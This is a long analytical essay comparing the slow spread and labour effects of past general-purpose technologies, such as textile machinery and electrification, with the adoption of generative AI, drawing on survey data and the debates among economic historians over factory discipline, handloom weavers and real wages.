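Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out the theory in 2021. Productivity growth first looks weak and then strong, partly because statisticians count a new machine as investment but mostly miss the time that staff spend redesigning work, retraining and correcting mistakes.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm takes five of them off production to reorganise the work around a new technology. Output falls to 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5%, although the firm has also produced know-how that the statistics don't count. When the reorganisation is finished, the same 100 workers make 115 units. Measured productivity has risen 21% from its low point, although the firm is only 15% more productive than at the start. Official figures understate progress while firms'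 uncounted investment grows faster than the stock of know-how it creates, and overstate progress later, when firms draw on that stock without adding much to it.

The J-curve is hard to use as a forecast because a disappointing technology also produces poor productivity figures in its early years. To tell a disappointing technology from a slow-starting one, economists need evidence that firms are making the hidden investments.

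Relying on a favourite precedent is also risky. In June, the economist Paul Krugman agreed in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026) that electrification was a good example, because it had helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers. But he thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical new technologies, and the boom that computers brought lasted only about ten years. An AI boom could arrive late, as electricity's did, and then end early.

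### Speed at the frontier and speed behind it

The record also depends on the country. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) joined estimates of income per person in the frontier economy, using Britain up to 1906 and the United States afterwards. Growth averaged about 0.2% a year from 1300 to 1700 and had risen to a little over 1% by 1906. The fastest doubling of income took 28 years, from 1929 to 1957. That is growth of about 2.5% a year, the ceiling that The Economist cites.

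Gordon attributes the peak to the inventions of 1870 to 1900, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing, which took about a century to have their full effect. He thinks many of the gains could happen only once. Passenger travel sped up until the Boeing 707 of 1958 and has not become faster since.

The 2.5% figure is the highest rate so far, but Gordon's data don't show that it is a limit. An economist in 1700 with four centuries of the same figures might have concluded that growth could not exceed 0.2% a year, and would have been wrong by a factor of twelve. Gordon does not treat past growth rates as permanent, though he expected them to fall. The 2.5% figure is also a poor guide to how fast a single trade can change. Machines wiped out hand-spinning in little more than fifty years while British income per person grew far more slowly than 2.5% a year.

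Countries behind the technological frontier have moved workers out of farming much faster than the United States did. Farming's share of South Korean employment fell from about 63% in 1963 to about 18% in 1990, according to official figures. That is nearly 17 percentage points a decade, almost four times the American pace between 1880 and 1960. In China, the share fell from about 70% in 1978 to about 24% in 2020, or 11 points a decade. South Korean and Chinese firms could buy equipment, copy methods and sell goods to richer countries, without having to invent the tractor, the spinning machine or the assembly line.

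These cases weaken the claim that people cannot change their work faster than Americans and Britons did. They suggest that change was slow in the leading economies largely because new methods took time to invent and perfect. But catch-up economies had advantages that workers displaced by AI might lack. The factories that hired people from Korean and Chinese villages were growing very quickly, and much of the shift came from young people who never took up farming.

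Most firms that use AI today can rent the same AI model as their competitors on the day it appears, much as a Korean mill could import a loom. But few firms have worked out how to run a hospital or an insurance office around AI, so the others have little to copy and must largely work it out themselves.

### How many people and firms use generative AI

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, has spread among individuals far faster than electricity did. The polling firm Verasight reported in *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) that 64% of American adults had used AI tools in the past month. But televisions were expensive, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free.

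The most useful figures on individuals come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report three measures from it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* counts everyone who used generative AI for any purpose. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* counts employed people who used it in their jobs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports how many more hours people who had used it for work in the past week said the same work would have taken without it.

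| Measure | Third quarter 2024 | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33.3% | 37.4% | 45.2% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.4% (fourth quarter) | 1.7% | 2.2% |

Workers' estimates of their own time savings are rough, but even if they were exact and every saved hour went into extra output, the total gain would be about 2%, less than one year's growth at the frontier's fastest pace. According to the FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which reports on the same survey, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week, but it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours.

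The hours figure is the fairest one to compare with the history of electricity, because historians measure electrification by the share of factory power that came from electric motors. Counting AI users is more like counting every factory with an electric lamp as electrified, since someone who asked a chatbot to tidy one email in the past week counts as a user. AI reached 6.3% of work hours in under four years. That is about twice the 3% of American homes that had electric lighting twenty years after Edison's bulb, but it is still a small part of work.

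Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. Since 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, tracks the newer series, which rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

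The bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The change seems to have made little difference, since 25.0% of firms reported using the technology in the survey ending on November 1.

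Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that about the same share was using it at the end of June. More recently, firms have underestimated their adoption. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI six months later. By the autumn, the actual share was about 25%.

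### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of about 1,000 American firms found that close to 80% did.

Much of the gap comes from whether a survey counts firms or the people who work for them. Suppose one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. John Haltiwanger, a University of Maryland economist who advises the Census Bureau, explained in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that 90% of American firms have fewer than 20 employees and that these firms employ only about a fifth of workers. When Haltiwanger and colleagues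 looked only at larger firms in the industries that use AI most, their figures rose to between 50% and 70%, close to those from the other surveys.

Haltiwanger concludes that AI has taken off in important parts of the economy but is not yet as widespread as a general-purpose technology should eventually become. In early May 2026, about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% of retailers, according to the Census Bureau.

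Many users also use AI very little. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In Germany, Schlenker, Tisch and Wischniewski (2026) found that 64% of employees used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call American adoption "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did with generative AI. For two out of five tasks, more than 20% of the people who did the task used AI for it, but that share did not exceed 70% for any task. People doing nearly identical work differ a great deal in whether they use AI.

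### What firms have reorganised

Adding AI to an existing job resembles replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts. A supplementary Census Bureau survey, answered by about 117,000 businesses from November 2025 to February 2026, gives some idea of how many firms have gone further. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common, although they account for much of the cost of making and moving goods.

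The tasks were mostly ones a single person can do at a desk, such as writing, editing, looking things up and analysing documents. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped workers with their existing tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI more widely also reported better commercial performance. This could be because reorganisation pays off, or because successful firms have more money to spend on AI. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey saw no effect from AI on their own firm's productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to raise it by 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percentage point a year.

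### The case for slow adoption and the case for fast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and treat improving AI methods, building useful products and spreading those products through the economy as separate processes. Laboratories can improve models within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that people, organisations and laws change more slowly and that large economic effects will therefore take decades. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users there need evidence that a system is reliable and regulators may require it.

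Some of the survey evidence fits this argument. Bick and colleagues compared AI use with published scores of how well AI could do each occupation's work. The scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations, depending on which one was used. One would expect a closer match if AI's abilities were the only limit. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, which the economists think may reflect modest technical skills, compliance rules and worries about private data. People with more freedom over how they worked tended to use it more than predicted.

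The argument for fast adoption is that AI faces fewer of the obstacles that delayed earlier technologies. Steam had to become cheaper than water power, and manufacturers had to develop tractors that could work among growing crops. Generative AI costs little to try, and people can use it on computers and phones they already own. Its developers can improve it for all their customers at once through the cloud (computers that users reach over the internet), and nobody has to scrap a factory to start using it. Kishtainy points out that productivity gains came faster from computing than from steam, and suggests that AI's will come faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies.

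AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision, could shorten the remaining delay. In Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*, an account of a public discussion, the business school professor Sanjog Misra said that people were talking to AI in January 2025, thinking with it by the end of that year and handing it work in early 2026. The economist Erik Hurst added that faster technologies leave workers less time for the adjustments that eased earlier transitions. If an agent can operate a firm's existing software, the firm does not have to rebuild that software first. If agents could also redesign the firm's procedures, they would speed up the step that held back electricity for decades.

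The argument that AI will spread quickly is strongest on price and installation, where the old obstacles have largely gone, and weaker on reorganising work. An agent can draft a new way of handling insurance claims in an afternoon, but people still have to agree to it, answer for its mistakes and satisfy the regulator. But adoption may deepen without any formal reorganisation. Bick and colleagues found that people who had learned to use generative AI for one task tended to take it up for others, which suggests that they mainly have to learn to use it once.

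New firms may adopt a technology faster than old firms, as new factories did in the 1920s, because they have no old way of working to abandon. Haltiwanger reports a new surge in American business formation in 2025 and 2026, concentrated partly in information and professional services, with an especially large rise in businesses that are unlikely to hire anyone. He and his colleagues are still testing one hypothesis, that AI now does work for which founders would once have needed support staff. The Census Bureau's adoption figures cover only businesses with employees, so they leave out firms that hire no one.

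## Accounts of how work was organised on the farm, in the factory and in the office

A man who wove cloth at home in 1780 and a man who minded a power loom in 1840 both count as weavers, but only the first could take Monday off. Historians rely on diaries, rule books, wage ledgers and testimony to Parliament to learn where people worked, who set the pace and what happened to someone who came late, because occupation counts and records of machines do not cover these things. These documents survive by chance, and employers wrote many of them.

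### Working to the task

In the best-known account, *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967), the English historian E. P. Thompson used the term task-orientation for work that people organise around jobs that need doing, such as milking a cow or finishing a piece of cloth, rather than around the clock. Cornelius Ashworth, who farmed and wove near Halifax, recorded this kind of life in his diary. On a rainy day he might weave eight or nine yards. On 25 January 1783 he wove two, walked to a nearby village, did odd jobs in the yard and wrote a letter. On other days he harvested, picked cherries, nursed a cow that had just calved or went to a public hanging.

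Craftsmen paid by the piece arranged their week just as loosely. Many kept "Saint Monday", an unofficial holiday that often ran into Tuesday, and made up for it with very long days before Saturday's payday. *Factory Discipline* (1999), a UC Davis course chapter, explains why employers accepted this. Owners of English knitting workshops paid by the piece and charged each knitter a fixed weekly rent for a machine. A machine worth 120 shillings brought in a shilling a week, or 43% of its value in a year, however fast the knitter was, so owners had little reason to care when people worked. In the 1840s probably more than 30,000 knitters worked on these terms, in shops often open 14 to 17 hours a day.

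Farm labourers on wages had less freedom. Thompson quotes the thresher and poet Stephen Duck, whose master counted the bushels and accused the men of idling away half their time. Mary Collier, a washerwoman, answered Duck in 1739 that women did their share in the fields and then went home to cook and look after the children. Farmers could also make workers go faster without a machine. In 1798 one farmer described sending his servants to mow beside labourers on piece rates, who kept the servants hard at work.

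The anthropologist Kevin Birth argues in *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time* (2022) that Thompson did not understand how earlier societies thought about time. The threshers Thompson himself describes are another reason to be wary of a simple contrast between free rural work and factory discipline.

### Merchants and home spinners

Most people who made textiles at home did not own what they made, because raw wool and cotton were expensive. Merchants handed out the fibre, collected the yarn or cloth and paid a rate per pound or piece, a system historians call putting-out. Two or so manufacturers in early eighteenth-century Lancashire each gave work to more than 2,000 people. A single weaver could need as many as ten spinners, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette, and because men did not spin, most textile workers were women.

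Spinners chose their own hours but had little say over their pay. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), found that the work was widespread, slow and badly paid. In Suffolk, merchants met once a year at the local wool hall and together fixed the spinners' piece rates. A woman in a village with no other work had to accept the rate or go without work.

These findings contradict the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that high British wages, including spinners' wages, made it worth inventing spinning machines. Allen assumed that a spinner produced a pound of yarn a day and earned eight pence for it, but Humphries and Schneider thought very few spinners did. In *Spinning their wheels*, Allen (2020) replied that they had relied too heavily on part-time spinners and that their data have little value for understanding the incentive to mechanise. He also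 offered new evidence for his own estimates.

Humphries and Schneider replied in *Losing the Thread* with an enlarged collection of 4,283 wage observations. They pointed out that a merchant who paid by the pound did not care how many days a spinner took to spin it, so the cost that might have driven invention was the piece rate, and they found no jump in it around 1760. Their reply is strong, but the rates vary so much that a modest rise would be hard to detect, and about half of the daily wages are estimated by multiplying a piece rate by a figure for output. If they are right, low pay did not protect the spinners from machines.

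Schneider has since measured how much work the machines replaced. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun by hand around 1770. The historian Craig Muldrew had put the number at over a million. Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources on whether women could find work. The largest is an 1834 survey of parishes by a government inquiry into poor relief. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none.

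Some of these parishes also appear in the books of Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770. More than 40% of them had spinning then, and only one place had little or irregular work for women. By the 1830s none of them reported any spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women. Women had spun in the months when farms did not need them, so without spinning many had work at harvest and nothing in winter. The new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. The 1834 replies are not enough to fully separate the effects of losing spinning from those of the depression in farming after 1815, but a number of parishes mentioned spinning without being asked.

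### The factory and its clocks

Employers tried to impose fixed hours before they had steam-driven machinery. Around 1700 the Crowley ironworks had a rule book of more than 100,000 words. The working day ran from five in the morning to eight at night, less an hour and a half for meals. A monitor, whose clock was the only one anyone could go by, kept a time sheet to the minute for every day worker and deducted time spent in alehouses, smoking, singing or reading the news.

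In some early textile mills the masters tried to keep workers from knowing the time. One mill hand testified that the master had taken a man's watch because the man had told the others the time. A Dundee worker recalled that managers put the clocks forward in the morning and back at night. Thompson traces the workers' response over three generations. The first learned from employers that time mattered, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. These mills were not yet typical. In 1820 Britain still had twice as many handloom weavers as factory workers, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026).

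Mill owners imposed discipline on their workers, though they could have kept paying by the piece and letting people come and go. Clark (1994), in *Factory Discipline*, argues that discipline succeeded mainly because it made people work harder than they would have chosen to, and that they accepted it for the money. On this view, workers "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder". The more usual explanation is coordination, since one absent worker might hold up everyone else.

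The UC Davis chapter makes the same argument, calculating weekly output as the weekly wage divided by the payment per unit. In the early nineteenth century, factory workers earned about 1.6 times as much per week as home and workshop workers using the same techniques, and 1.17 times as much per unit. They therefore produced about 1.37 times as much per week (1.6/1.17).

The chapter compares two imaginary weaving mills to find out whether coordination could explain the higher pay. In one, everybody works the same 66 hours a week. The other opens for 79.2 hours, and people come when they like as long as they finish 66 hours' work by the end of the week. The second mill needs more supervision, more coal, and up to 13.2 hours' worth of half-finished work at each stage so that nobody has to wait for an absent colleague. These extras come to about 3% of the wage bill, far too little to cover the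 17% premium.

The cost of machinery accounts for much more. Suppose a worker makes goods worth 30 shillings a week on a machine that costs 10 a week, which leaves 20 for wages. If the worker produces a third more, the goods are worth 40 shillings and the machine still costs 10, so 30 are left for wages, which can rise by half. Without the machine, they could rise only by a third. Discipline should therefore appear where workers use expensive equipment, even if their jobs hardly depend on one another.

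Potteries are a good test of whether coordination was the reason for discipline, because a single pot could pass through 29 pairs of hands but the potters used little machinery. In 1931 a potter could still report that there was no set time for starting or stopping, which is evidence against that explanation. Josiah Wedgwood had tried to impose discipline in the eighteenth century with fines and an early system of clocking in, but Thompson believes the potters returned to many of their old ways once he was no longer there to watch them.

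The size of the fines also suggests that mills wanted more than coordination. A weaver who came five minutes late typically lost two hours' wages. By the chapter's estimate, a worker who came an hour late would have cost the mill only about nine minutes' pay if it had stayed open longer.

Clark may credit discipline with too much of factory workers' extra output. People who chose factory work may have been harder workers to begin with, and many home workers also had land to farm. Small British experiments in the early twentieth century avoided this problem by comparing the same people under different conditions. In one, eight pieceworkers produced 7.6% more on days when they had to keep silent, but they greatly disliked those days.

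A more serious objection is that many factory hands had not chosen the bargain. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, found that the early mills employed mostly children, because adults without factory experience were unproductive there. These children had not hired a capitalist to make up for a lack of self-control. Acemoglu and Johnson agree with Thompson that many adults went into the mills because they had no other way to earn a living.

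### Clerks, managers and customers

Large firms needed supervisors, and then people to check on the supervisors. According to the Crowley rules, clerks had hidden the idleness of workers on day wages. The firm therefore appointed a monitor and made the warden of the mill sign a sworn statement about the time accounts every week. Railways later had the same problem with staff spread over hundreds of miles of track, and became early employers of salaried managers. American firms also mechanised supervision. The first printing time recorders appeared in the United States in 1885, and time-and-motion study later broke each job into movements that an observer could time.

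Offices also kept fixed hours, but the cost of machinery cannot explain this, because a clerk with a desk and a pen used very little capital. A more likely reason is that a clerk's output is hard to measure. A merchant could weigh yarn and pay by the pound, but an hour of answering letters is much harder to price, so employers paid for time and then had to check that clerks were working.

In face-to-face services the customer has to be present, so a barber cannot build up a stock of haircuts to cover absences, as the imaginary mill with flexible hours did with unfinished cloth. Shops, hospitals and schools therefore had good reason to coordinate people's hours, even where they owned little equipment.

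Care is the modern work most like that on Ashworth's farm. Thompson observed that a mother of young children still worked to their needs more than to the clock. Home aides, whose numbers have kept growing in the United States, do similar work for pay. Their employers measure their time in hours, but how long the work takes depends on what the patient needs.

### What AI has reorganised so far

In her Financial Times column on the Industrial Revolution, Sarah O'Connor says she thinks wage and job figures are the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. She quotes Thompson's remark that some of the bitterest conflicts were over things "not encompassed by cost-of-living series", such as health, working hours and independence. She sees signs of the same today. When Anthropic interviewed 80,000 users of its chatbot Claude in 159 countries, they worried about jobs, but also about reliability,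 their own autonomy and the decline of their mental abilities. Claude users are not a cross-section of workers, but their answers support her point that people care about more than pay.

We can learn more from wage data than O'Connor allows. Factories paid 17% more than the home worker's rate, which is a rough price for the freedom that workers gave up. But this average leaves out people who had no choice, such as the children in the mills, as well as the spinners who lost their work altogether.

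Most firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey had added it to existing jobs without reorganising much around it. Sanjog Misra described a larger change, the shift to handing AI agents whole pieces of work.

Directing AI agents is more like putting-out than factory work. In putting-out, a merchant also gave out a job, left a spinner to do it, inspected the result, and had to deal with late and faulty work. But an agent has no human worker in the spinner's position to earn an income, as hundreds of thousands of women did from putting-out. The fee for an agent goes to the company that sells it.

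Clark's reasoning suggests that people who direct agents will be freer to choose their own hours if their firm pays for AI by use. Such a firm loses nothing on the software when an employee takes a long lunch. A firm that rents a fixed amount of computing power pays for it even when the agents are idle, as a mill owner paid for an idle loom, so it has a reason to keep its staff at their desks.

Economists dispute how much AI has contributed to the weak hiring of young workers since 2022. A team that gave AI agents the routine work it once gave beginners would be doing the reverse of what the early cotton mills did. Galbi found that the share of children in the mills fell as the industry grew and a market for experienced adult workers developed. Many of those adults had presumably learned the work in the mills as children. Firms that stop hiring beginners can hire experienced people from one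 another for some years, but if every firm stops, there will eventually be too few experienced workers.

Monitoring has the clearest precedent, since software that logs what an office worker does all day is a more thorough version of the Crowley time sheet. Acemoglu and Johnson warn that AI may make the remaining jobs worse, and that monitoring technology can shift bargaining power to firms. AI might also make office work easier to measure, and an employer who can measure results has less need to count hours. But linen mills in Belfast could already measure results in the 1890s, and 21 of 32 paid workers by the piece and still locked them out for being a few minutes late.

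## Estimates of wages and income in industrial Britain

Factory hands produced and earned more per week than home workers, but this does not settle whether British workers as a whole shared in the period's growth. Economic historians have tried to find out by comparing national estimates of pay and output. They mostly agree on how much employers paid but disagree about prices, and their choice of price index largely determines whether they conclude that capitalists took most of the gains or that workers kept their share.

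### Allen's pause

Allen (2009) gave the debate its name and best-known numbers in *Engels' pause*. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that Manchester's workers stayed poor while manufacturers grew rich, and Allen thought the national estimates supported him. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but Charles Feinstein's index of real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

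Frey's 2019 book *The Technology Trap* used the first pair of figures as a warning about AI. *Automation and its enemies*, a column by Frey and Rahbari from the same year, argued that the Luddites' opposition to machines made sense because the gains went to industrialists and not to them.

To see who received the rest of the gains, Allen multiplied average earnings by the number of workers, and average rent by the area of farmland, and subtracted both from national output. He counted the remainder as profit. By this estimate, the yearly profit on £100 of capital rose from about £10 in the late eighteenth century to more than £20 by the middle of the nineteenth. Because profit is the remainder, any error that makes total wages too low makes profits too high by the same amount.

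Allen explains both the pause and its end by a shortage of capital. The new technology made workers more productive, but only if somebody paid for mills and machines, and for housing in the towns that grew around them. Capital and labour were poor substitutes for each other. In Allen's model, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital would lead firms to use only about 2% more capital per worker. Capital was therefore scarce, and its owners earned more. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits raised investment from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and higher productivity then raised wages.

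When Allen removed the speed-up in productivity from the model, output per worker did not grow and inequality did not rise. When he removed population growth instead, wages rose almost in step with output and the pause in wage growth disappeared, because the economy no longer had to equip and house so many more people. But population growth alone was not enough to cause a pause, since it was just as fast after 1860, when wages rose.

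The model reproduces the timing of the pause well. But Allen fitted it to a ten-point fall in labour's share of income between 1770 and 1860, so although the model can explain that fall, it is not evidence that the fall happened.

### Crafts's re-estimate

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) re-examines the two headline figures, a 46% rise in output per worker and a 12% rise in wages. Allen's own method gives a 39% rise in output per worker, and a newer series by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues gives 38%. The 12% rise in wages is based on Feinstein's prices, and using Allen's own price index instead gives 18%.

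Crafts started the main comparison in 1770, the year after Watt's patent and Richard Arkwright's patent for the water frame, a spinning machine. By 1820 output per worker had risen by 15.9% and real earnings by 11.6%. By 1840 the gains were 43.9% and 27.1%, so output per worker had grown 1.6 times as much as earnings, compared with 3.8 times in Frey's figures. Wages still lagged, but the slow growth in output per worker over the first fifty years, despite the famous inventions, is more striking.

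### Two ways to adjust a wage for prices

Economists can divide a money wage by the cost of living or by the price of what the country produces. Suppose a mill hand earns 100 pence a week, cloth sells for a penny a yard and bread costs 10 pence a loaf. Later the price of cloth falls to half a penny, while the wage and the price of bread stay the same. The mill owner now has to sell 200 yards of cloth instead of 100 to pay the wage. The mill hand, who spends the wage on bread, can still buy only ten loaves. The wage has doubled when measured in cloth but has not changed when measured in bread.

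Crafts calls these measures real product wages and real consumption earnings. Adjusting wages for the cost of living is the right way to measure living standards. Adjusting them for the price of output (the GDP deflator, an average price for everything the country produces) is the right way to measure how employers and workers divided the proceeds, because wages and output are then in the same prices.

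The two measures diverged because Britain exported cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper, and imported food. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840. Britain had to export far more cloth to buy the same amount of grain, so part of the gain from better machines went to foreign customers rather than to British mill owners and workers.

From 1800 to 1830, output per worker rose by 0.31% a year. Earnings rose by 0.15% a year when adjusted for the cost of living and by 0.59% when adjusted for the price of output. The cost-of-living measure suggests that employers kept most of the gain in output per worker, while the output-price measure suggests that workers received more than the full gain.

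### The labour-share calculation

The labour share is the real product wage divided by output per worker, or (w/p) ÷ (Y/L), where w is the wage and p is the price of output. If we know the share in one year, we can calculate it for any other year from the growth in the real product wage and output per worker between the two years.

Crafts used a figure from Allen's data, 55.8%, for labour's share of income in 1800. With 1770 as 100, the real product wage rose from 104.2 in 1800 to 139.8 in 1840, a factor of 1.342. Output per worker rose from 113.8 to 143.9 over the same period, a factor of 1.265. This gives a labour share in 1840 of 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.265, or 59.2%.

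Putting earnings adjusted for the cost of living into the same formula gives about 51%, close to the 49% that Allen found. Most of the gap between the two historians in 1840 therefore comes from the choice of price index. By 1860 the index explains less than half of it, and the rest comes from other differences in their data. These are their shares of national income, in per cent:

| Year | Land, both | Labour, Crafts | Capital, Crafts | Labour, Allen | Capital, Allen |
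|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 18.3 | 55.8 | 25.9 | 55.8 | 25.9 |
| 1820 | 15.8 | 59.0 | 25.2 | 48.3 | 35.9 |
| 1840 | 12.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 | 49.0 | 38.5 |
| 1860 | 8.5 | 60.2 | 31.3 | 44.4 | 47.1 |

The figure of 60.2% for labour's share in 1860 doesn't quite match Crafts's own index numbers, which give about 62%. On either figure, the share rose after 1800. It had fallen before then, from 61% in 1770, and Crafts suggests that if the term "Engels' pause" fits any period, it fits the late eighteenth century.

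Allen anticipated the objection about prices and repeated the calculation in the money of the time. Labour's share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But this check used estimates of national income that Broadberry's series has since improved on. The best evidence for Crafts's view comes from Allen's own later work. In 2019 Allen used social tables, in which writers of the period listed the country's classes and their incomes, and found that labour's share was 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

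Profits could take a larger share of income almost without reducing labour's because land's share was shrinking. Between 1770 and 1860, on Crafts's figures, capital's share rose by 14.1 points, land's fell by 13.3 and labour's fell by 0.8. Landlords did not get poorer, but their rents grew more slowly than the economy. From 1830 to 1860, the area of farmland grew by about 0.1% a year and the real rent of an acre by 0.5%, while national output grew by 2.3%. Mill owners, merchants and railway shareholders earned a larger share of income, which Crafts describes as a shift from the old rich to the new rich. The change was large, and it is compatible with Engels' observation that industrialists were prospering.

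### Higher estimates of wages

Other historians think wages grew more than Allen or Crafts assumed. Gregory Clark's estimates show real earnings rising by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's show a 35% rise. In Clark's figures, wages grew faster than output per worker. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer either set, and kept Allen's earnings to test whether Allen's conclusion would hold with better output data. Using the higher wages would have raised labour's share further.

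Acemoglu and Johnson attribute Clark's disagreement with Feinstein and Allen almost entirely to different estimates of consumer prices after 1815. All three find that real wages were flat before then. From 1815 to 1851, Clark estimates that real wages rose 51%, Allen 25% and Feinstein 21%.

Estimates of real wages depend heavily on the budget share and price assigned to bread. In 2005 Clark gave bread and flour 18.5% of a working family's budget, relying partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, while Allen gave them 28.5%. Allen tested each share by calculating how much wheat it implied the country ate and comparing that with the supply. Clark's share implied too little wheat and Feinstein's too much. Clark later gave bread a larger share. Clark had also estimated the price of bread from the price of wheat, because he suspected that the quality of loaves had declined, whereas Allen used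 recorded prices for a loaf whose quality was defined by law. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen. On bread their position is stronger, because recorded prices for a standard loaf are better evidence than an estimate based on the price of wheat.

### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers' real wages fell whichever index is used. In 1806 they earned about 240 pence (20 shillings) a week, twice as much as cotton factory workers. By 1820 they earned 99 pence, while factory pay was still about 120. Consumer prices rose by only about 10% between the early 1800s and the mid-1820s, so higher food prices explain little of the collapse in real wages that Acemoglu and Johnson report.

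The average money wage also fell in cotton, the industry where productivity was rising fastest. Acemoglu and Johnson weighted the pay of weavers and factory workers by their numbers and found that it fell from 200 pence a week to 108.

A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings would buy, and averaged the four. The average fell from 281 pounds in 1797 to 1804 to 103 pounds in 1818 to 1825. Some of the witnesses were weavers asking for help and may have exaggerated, but people with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts. Fixed costs also took a larger share of earnings as they fell. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 25 in 1819, but looms and rent took 5 shillings and 3 pence in both years.

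The power loom is a doubtful explanation for the early fall in handloom weavers' pay, although it is the usual one and the MIT Stone Center gives it as the cause of the collapse. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, and power looms became common only during the 1820s. The number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, even as their pay fell. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so the high wages that cheap yarn had created probably drew in more people than the trade could support. Machines then prevented a recovery. By 1830 weavers earned 75 pence a week, the same money wage as in 1770, and by 1850 only about 40,000 of them were left.

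Many weavers stayed in the trade long after factory work paid better. Some historians attribute this to a love of independence. Acemoglu and Johnson partly agree, but point out that cotton factories employed only 126,000 people in 1820 and often preferred to hire women and children. Lancashire had no other booming industry that could employ a quarter of a million weavers.

Crafts accepts that mechanisation was "devastating" for some workers, including the weavers. This is compatible with a stable labour share, because a national average can hold steady while one group's income collapses and another's grows.

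### New tasks and bargaining power

Acemoglu and Johnson build a general argument on the weavers by combining Ricardo's change of mind about machinery with Thompson's history of the English working class. Ricardo rejected the case against machinery when the writer John Barton put it to him in a letter in 1817. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting loudly about their pay. That August, in the Peterloo Massacre, the authorities used force to break up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people calling for political reform in Manchester. These events may have changed his mind.

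The economic historian Joel Mokyr reads Ricardo's new chapter less gloomily. In his view, Ricardo still expected higher productivity to increase saving, and more saving to increase the demand for labour in the long run. Allen's model follows a similar sequence.

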